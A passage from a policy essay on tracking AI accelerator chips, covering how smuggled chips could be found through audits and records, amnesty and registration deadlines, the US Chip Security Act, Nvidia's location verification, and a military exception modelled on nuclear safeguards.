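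Memory purchases offer another check. Suppose each accelerator uses one of these dies and eight stacks of memory. The declared 300,000 would need 2.4 million stacks. If the packaging plant had bought 2.64 million, the extra 240,000 would be enough for the 30,000 hidden chips. The extra stacks might have an innocent explanation, such as spare stock or failures during assembly, but inspectors would know what to ask about. This check works only if inspectors can see all the memory suppliers' sales, and they currently couldn't see Huawei's supply.

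### Chips sold before a scheme begins

Even perfect accounting at the factory would not cover AI chips that makers had already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that had identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This is a rough guess, but even a tenth of that number would be enough for a very large data center.

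These chips are much harder to find by searching for buildings when the sites are small. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data center with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can pass for a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter shipping container, so a million missing chips could be hidden in 10,000 containers.

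Unregistered chips should become a smaller problem with time. If one million of 20.2 million chips are unregistered when a scheme begins, their share is 5 percent. If makers then add five million registered chips a year, that share falls to 2.5 percent after four years, even if nobody scraps any of the old ones. Their share of the world's computing power would fall faster, because newer chips are more powerful. Guns don't become obsolete like this, and American police still find many that are more than 20 years old. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous AI system, so a hidden stock of old chips could stay dangerous for longer than its age suggests.

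### An amnesty or a deadline?

Gun owners have a mixed record of registering weapons they already have. Since 2019 California has required anyone with a home-made gun to get a serial number for it from the state. But *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* estimates that home-made guns rose to about 20 percent of recovered crime guns by 2021. Some of that rise may reflect police enforcing the new law, but criminals who chose a gun because it couldn't be traced had little reason to request a serial number.

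New York set a deadline in 2014 for registering assault weapons. Owners had registered about 44,500 by mid-2015, whereas the gun industry had estimated the state had around a million. Canada did much better with ordinary rifles and shotguns, and its register eventually held about seven million guns. But the cost of its licensing and registration program grew to around a billion Canadian dollars, and Parliament abolished the register for ordinary long guns in 2012.

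An amnesty can help if owners are afraid to come forward. In 1968 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish people for failing to register illegal machine guns and similar weapons, because registering would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress changed the law and held a one-month amnesty that November, and owners registered tens of thousands of weapons. In October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop broadly enforcing registration under the same system for silencers and short-barreled rifles and shotguns (Williams, 2026, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*). A judge had declared large parts of the underlying 1934 law unconstitutional (CBS News, 2026, *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law*).

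Chip owners should be easier to register than gun owners. If the companies that own the 15.7 million chips in Epoch AI's data all registered them, a scheme would start with 78 percent of the world's stock of AI chips. Makers' sales and warranty records could identify many of the other buyers. Governments could also make unregistered chips less useful after the deadline by barring makers from repairing them or updating their software, and by barring companies from buying them or accepting them as loan collateral. A gun owner who ignores a deadline loses much less, because the gun still works and doesn't need its maker's support.

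These penalties would not affect an owner in a country outside the scheme who never needed the maker's help. An amnesty might bring in some smuggled chips from other countries, but it would also reward the smugglers' customers. Announcing it in advance could even encourage a rush of smuggling before the deadline. Governments could limit this by accepting only chips made before the announcement and checking production dates against the maker's records.

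## Who would keep the chip records, and would states share them?

Companies could keep the chip records themselves, as American gun makers and dealers do, or each government could run a register for its own territory. An exporting country could also keep a register of the chips its companies sell abroad, or an international body could hold or compare everyone's records.

### Four possible record keepers

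| Record keeper | Who can see what | Who can cheat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Each company sees its own sales, and a government sees the answers to its requests | Any company that alters or loses its entries | Lowest, mostly staff time |
| Each state | Each government sees the chips on its own territory | The government, or a company it protects | A register in every country, including those with few officials to run it |
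| The exporting state | One government sees buyers and sites in many countries | Foreign buyers that file false reports, and the exporting state with its own chips | Falls mostly on exporters and their customers |
| An international body | Its staff see every list, or only the mismatches | A state that leaves chips off its list, or staff who leak | Inspectors and secure computers, which the members pay for |

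The Gigabyte rack that turned up in Shanghai is a useful test of all four. Gigabyte's own records identified the buyer, but the company searched them only after Bloomberg's report.

If Taiwan and Malaysia had each run a register, Taiwan's would have recorded the rack leaving and Malaysia's would have recorded it arriving. Malaysian officials could have noticed the rack was missing when its owner next reported its inventory, but Taiwan would have found out only if Malaysia chose to share this. A big advantage of national registers is that a government can compel every company on its territory to report, including small second-hand brokers. But a government that benefits from smuggling could record a missing rack as scrapped.

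Under an American register of exported chips, a Malaysian customer would have to tell the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) where a rack of chips was as a condition of buying it, even if the Malaysian government objected. Malaysian companies would then be giving a foreign government a list of their country's data centers. Malaysia would get no information in return unless Washington shared the records, and those records would not include Huawei's chips.

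An international body could have asked China about the rack, provided China was a member. Of the four arrangements, only this one would make both the United States and China account for their own chips to somebody else. Baker's rough estimate is that chip inspections would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear verification. The same amount spread over five million new accelerators a year would be €30 each, a little over 0.1 percent of the price in the Houston case.

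### What the proposals require

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contains an early proposal for an international AI chip registry, one of four ways it presents for governments to see who is developing advanced AI. Makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and every chip would need a unique identifier so that the registry could track it between owners. The 19 authors disagreed about which of the paper's ideas, if any, were desirable.

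Baker models chip accounts on nuclear safeguards, under which a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and international inspectors check the declaration. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they need identifiers to count chips, because otherwise an operator could show them the same 1,000 accelerators at two sites. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend later. Nuclear inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

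Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips. In the first, inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately and would depend less on identifiers, because a chip that never moves needs no new record. In the second, each chip proves its location remotely by how quickly it responds, which makes a copied serial number useless. They also suggest that data centers keep a register of what their chips have been doing, to show that the computing time unaccounted for is too little to train a forbidden model. That calculation needs a reliable count of the chips, so it depends on the register of the chips themselves.

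Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a chip location registry and six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories, where a registry's first entries would come from. Koopmanschap and Barten would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. This requires an identifier that exists before packaging, such as the ECID on each die. They assessed only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are probably the harder part of running a registry.

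### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, comes closest to creating a register. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' page tracking the bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a later version as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-center chip that goes abroad or changes hands there. The department could choose among several mechanisms, and vary them by region and company:

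- Somebody regularly audits or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- An American company, or another that the department considers reliable, confirms in writing that all its chips are accounted for. The bill calls this attestation, but it involves no cryptographic proof from the chip.
- A landmark server checks the chip's location by response time.
- The department approves some other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

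Huizenga's text allows but does not require the department to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current end user of each one. The department may also require anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships or guards the chips to supply this information. The text does not mention serial numbers, but the department could hardly keep such a record without some identifier for each chip.

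The bill would not apply to chips inside the United States. The department could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they burdened American competitiveness too heavily. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the register should be compulsory because the records could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator that knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The original bill gave the department 180 days to require the mechanisms, half the time it would have now.

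The reporting duty also weakened between March and June. Under the committee's text, which Rehman quotes, the final regulations must require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under Huizenga's version, the regulations "may" require it. If the department chose not to, companies wouldn't have to tell BIS when a data center's chips stopped responding.

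The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's was the last approval needed. The final text was due within days and may differ from Huizenga's. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Knowing the country would help catch smuggling into China, but matching chips to a data center's list also requires knowing which building they are in.

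No other country seems to require a register of accelerators by serial number. Malaysia's permits cover shipments, and the approved data centers that already report their inventories to BIS do so under American rules.

### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost BIS $12 million up to 2031 and require ten more employees to write the regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate doesn't mention running a register or inspecting data centers, so doing either seriously would probably cost more.

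The office also expects the cost to companies that don't need a license to stay below $214 million a year, because they would only have to hand over information they already have. Even the full $214 million, spread over five million accelerators, would be about $43 each. But the office gives no figure for what licensed exporters would spend on audits and location checks, which is probably the largest expense. Exporters would presumably pass some of it on to buyers. The office leaves it out because it does not count new conditions on export licenses as a mandate on business, since nobody has a right to a license.

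Buyers may worry more about delay than about price. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a Malaysian office, called BIS's November license rule "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said in Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would gladly use Nvidia's tracking software if that helped its customers get approved.

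Supporters of the bill have offered buyers this kind of exchange from the start. The original text, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), argues that better detection of smuggling would let the United States send partner countries larger shipments with fewer formalities. The June version calls for the Commerce Department to recommend such changes, but does not promise buyers anything.

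### Nvidia's position

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

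Two weeks later Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. The company also said it would keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery. By then it was under heavy political pressure. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

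Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for its plan. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to tell Malaysia from Singapore, since all of Singapore is within 20 miles of Malaysia. The checks also couldn't identify a building, so a register would still need the owner to report the address.

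A fifth arrangement would be for Nvidia to keep a worldwide register of its own customers. Nvidia knows the chips better than any government and can refuse to supply owners that don't cooperate. But it would lose sales if it found that a large customer had been smuggling chips, so somebody else should be able to check its records.

### Secrets and targets

Sastry and colleagues count leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the main risks of regulating computing power. A complete register would show how fast each AI company was expanding, and where, months before its new data centers opened. Rivals and intelligence agencies would want to steal it. Comparing the lists in encrypted form, as described earlier, would avoid the need for one office to hold them all, but inspectors would still learn a good deal about any data center they visited.

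Governments may object more to listing the sites than to listing the sales, because an enemy could use the addresses to target missile strikes or sabotage. Baker replies that governments have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

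A complete register of addresses would give an enemy a lot of new information, even though large data centers are easy to see from above. When Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to look for the largest sites, it found facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A wider search would find more. An international body could reduce the danger by giving each site a code number and asking for the address only when it had drawn that site for inspection. Location checks by response time also reveal only a chip's general area, which Scher and Thiergart count as an advantage.

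### Chinese suspicion

China has already objected to tracking features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, after reports that senators would add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defense bill, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. His statement, in Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, was about supply chains in general and did not mention tracking.

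Huizenga's text offers some reassurance because it doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require physical hardware changes for location checks, a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a kill switch. But it doesn't forbid these measures either, which a Chinese official would probably notice.

Serial numbers should cause less suspicion than tracking software, because a number on a module sends no signals and China could read and report it without running American code. Attestation is harder to accept because each country would have to trust the other's chip makers. The United States and China may therefore find it easier to agree on having inspectors read numbers and test chips on site than on remote checks, even though the visits are more intrusive.

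### The fear of a central register

Fear of confiscation lies behind the American ban on a gun register, and chip owners might share that fear. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over computing power could concentrate power in too few hands. They also discuss a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price. They don't recommend this, but a complete register would make it much easier for a government to do.

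Most owners of AI chips are large companies, which already report their assets to tax offices, lenders and insurers. A register also doesn't need to include home computers. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small amounts of computing power and ordinary chips, and the Chip Security Act covers only products for data centers.

The bill avoids most of this dispute by exempting chips inside the United States. But the United States probably has more accelerators than any other country, and BIS would have no record of most of them, including any that smugglers bought there. China would also have little reason to open its records to a country that kept none for its domestic chips.

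### Would a political commitment be enough?

The main argument for a political text in 2005 was that it would cover every state at once. That matters less for AI chips. American companies design most of the world's supply, and China has the only other large industry, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the chips. Each could also stop sharing its records as soon as the other did, which is a stronger threat than any state could make over an unanswered small arms trace request.

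Withholding is also easier to notice when governments exchange complete lists on fixed dates. A government that doesn't answer a question about one rifle may have lost the file. But if two governments have agreed to exchange lists every March and September, and one list doesn't arrive, the other government knows that day.

Arms control has used both formal treaties and less formal agreements. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, resembled a chip register in design. Every long-range missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, the two countries exchanged lists twice a year, and inspectors could check the numbers on site. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Baker notes was not a formal treaty, gave IAEA inspectors wide access. The United States pulled out in 2018, and Iran later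 restricted the inspectors. Both agreements lasted about as long as the governments wanted them to, and their legal form seems to have made little difference.

A political commitment also has practical advantages over a treaty, which would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. And the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China does not recognize as a state and would not accept as a party to a treaty. TSMC could still supply its production list under an arrangement similar to the one the IAEA uses in Taiwan. The agency has inspected nuclear facilities there for decades under an agreement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

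Each country would need a domestic law that makes companies keep the records and admit inspectors, because a promise between governments doesn't oblige a data center in Texas or a reseller in Shenzhen to report anything. The Chip Security Act would not be enough for this, because it exempts chips inside the United States. With such laws in place, a political commitment would probably be enough to start exchanging lists. It would be a weaker basis for limiting how many chips each side may have, because a government that gave up chips would want some assurance that the next American president or Chinese leader would keep the bargain.

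### A national security exception

When a state uses the Tracing Instrument's national security exception to refuse a trace request, the damage is limited to one gun. The same exception could make reconciliation useless. Inspectors would be relying on this sum:

missing chips = chips supplied − chips listed − chips scrapped − chips withheld as secret

Suppose a country has received five million accelerators. It lists 4.7 million at named sites, proves that it has scrapped 40,000, and says that its armed forces and intelligence agencies hold 250,000 at secret sites. That leaves 10,000 missing. If the country can decide how many locations to withhold, it can hide the shortfall by saying that 260,000 are at secret sites.

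Neither the United States nor China is likely to sign an agreement without some exception for military computing. Nuclear safeguards have a military exception that works better than the Instrument's. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a country may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a non-weapons military use, such as submarine fuel, but it must tell the agency the material's total quantity and composition.

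For chips, the exception could let a country hide where an accelerator is and what it does, but not that it exists. The country would give inspectors a sealed list of its secret chips' identifiers in advance, for instance by publishing a Merkle root, as in the proposal for TSMC. This would prevent it from classifying a chip as secret after somebody had asked about it.

Inspectors could also pick identifiers from the secret list and ask the country to bring those accelerators to a neutral office, so nobody would have to visit the site. If 10,000 of the 260,000 were missing, 77 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip should reveal little about its work. Military users might still refuse to let chips leave the building. In that case, the secret category would need a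 strict size limit, because any chip in it could have gone somewhere else.
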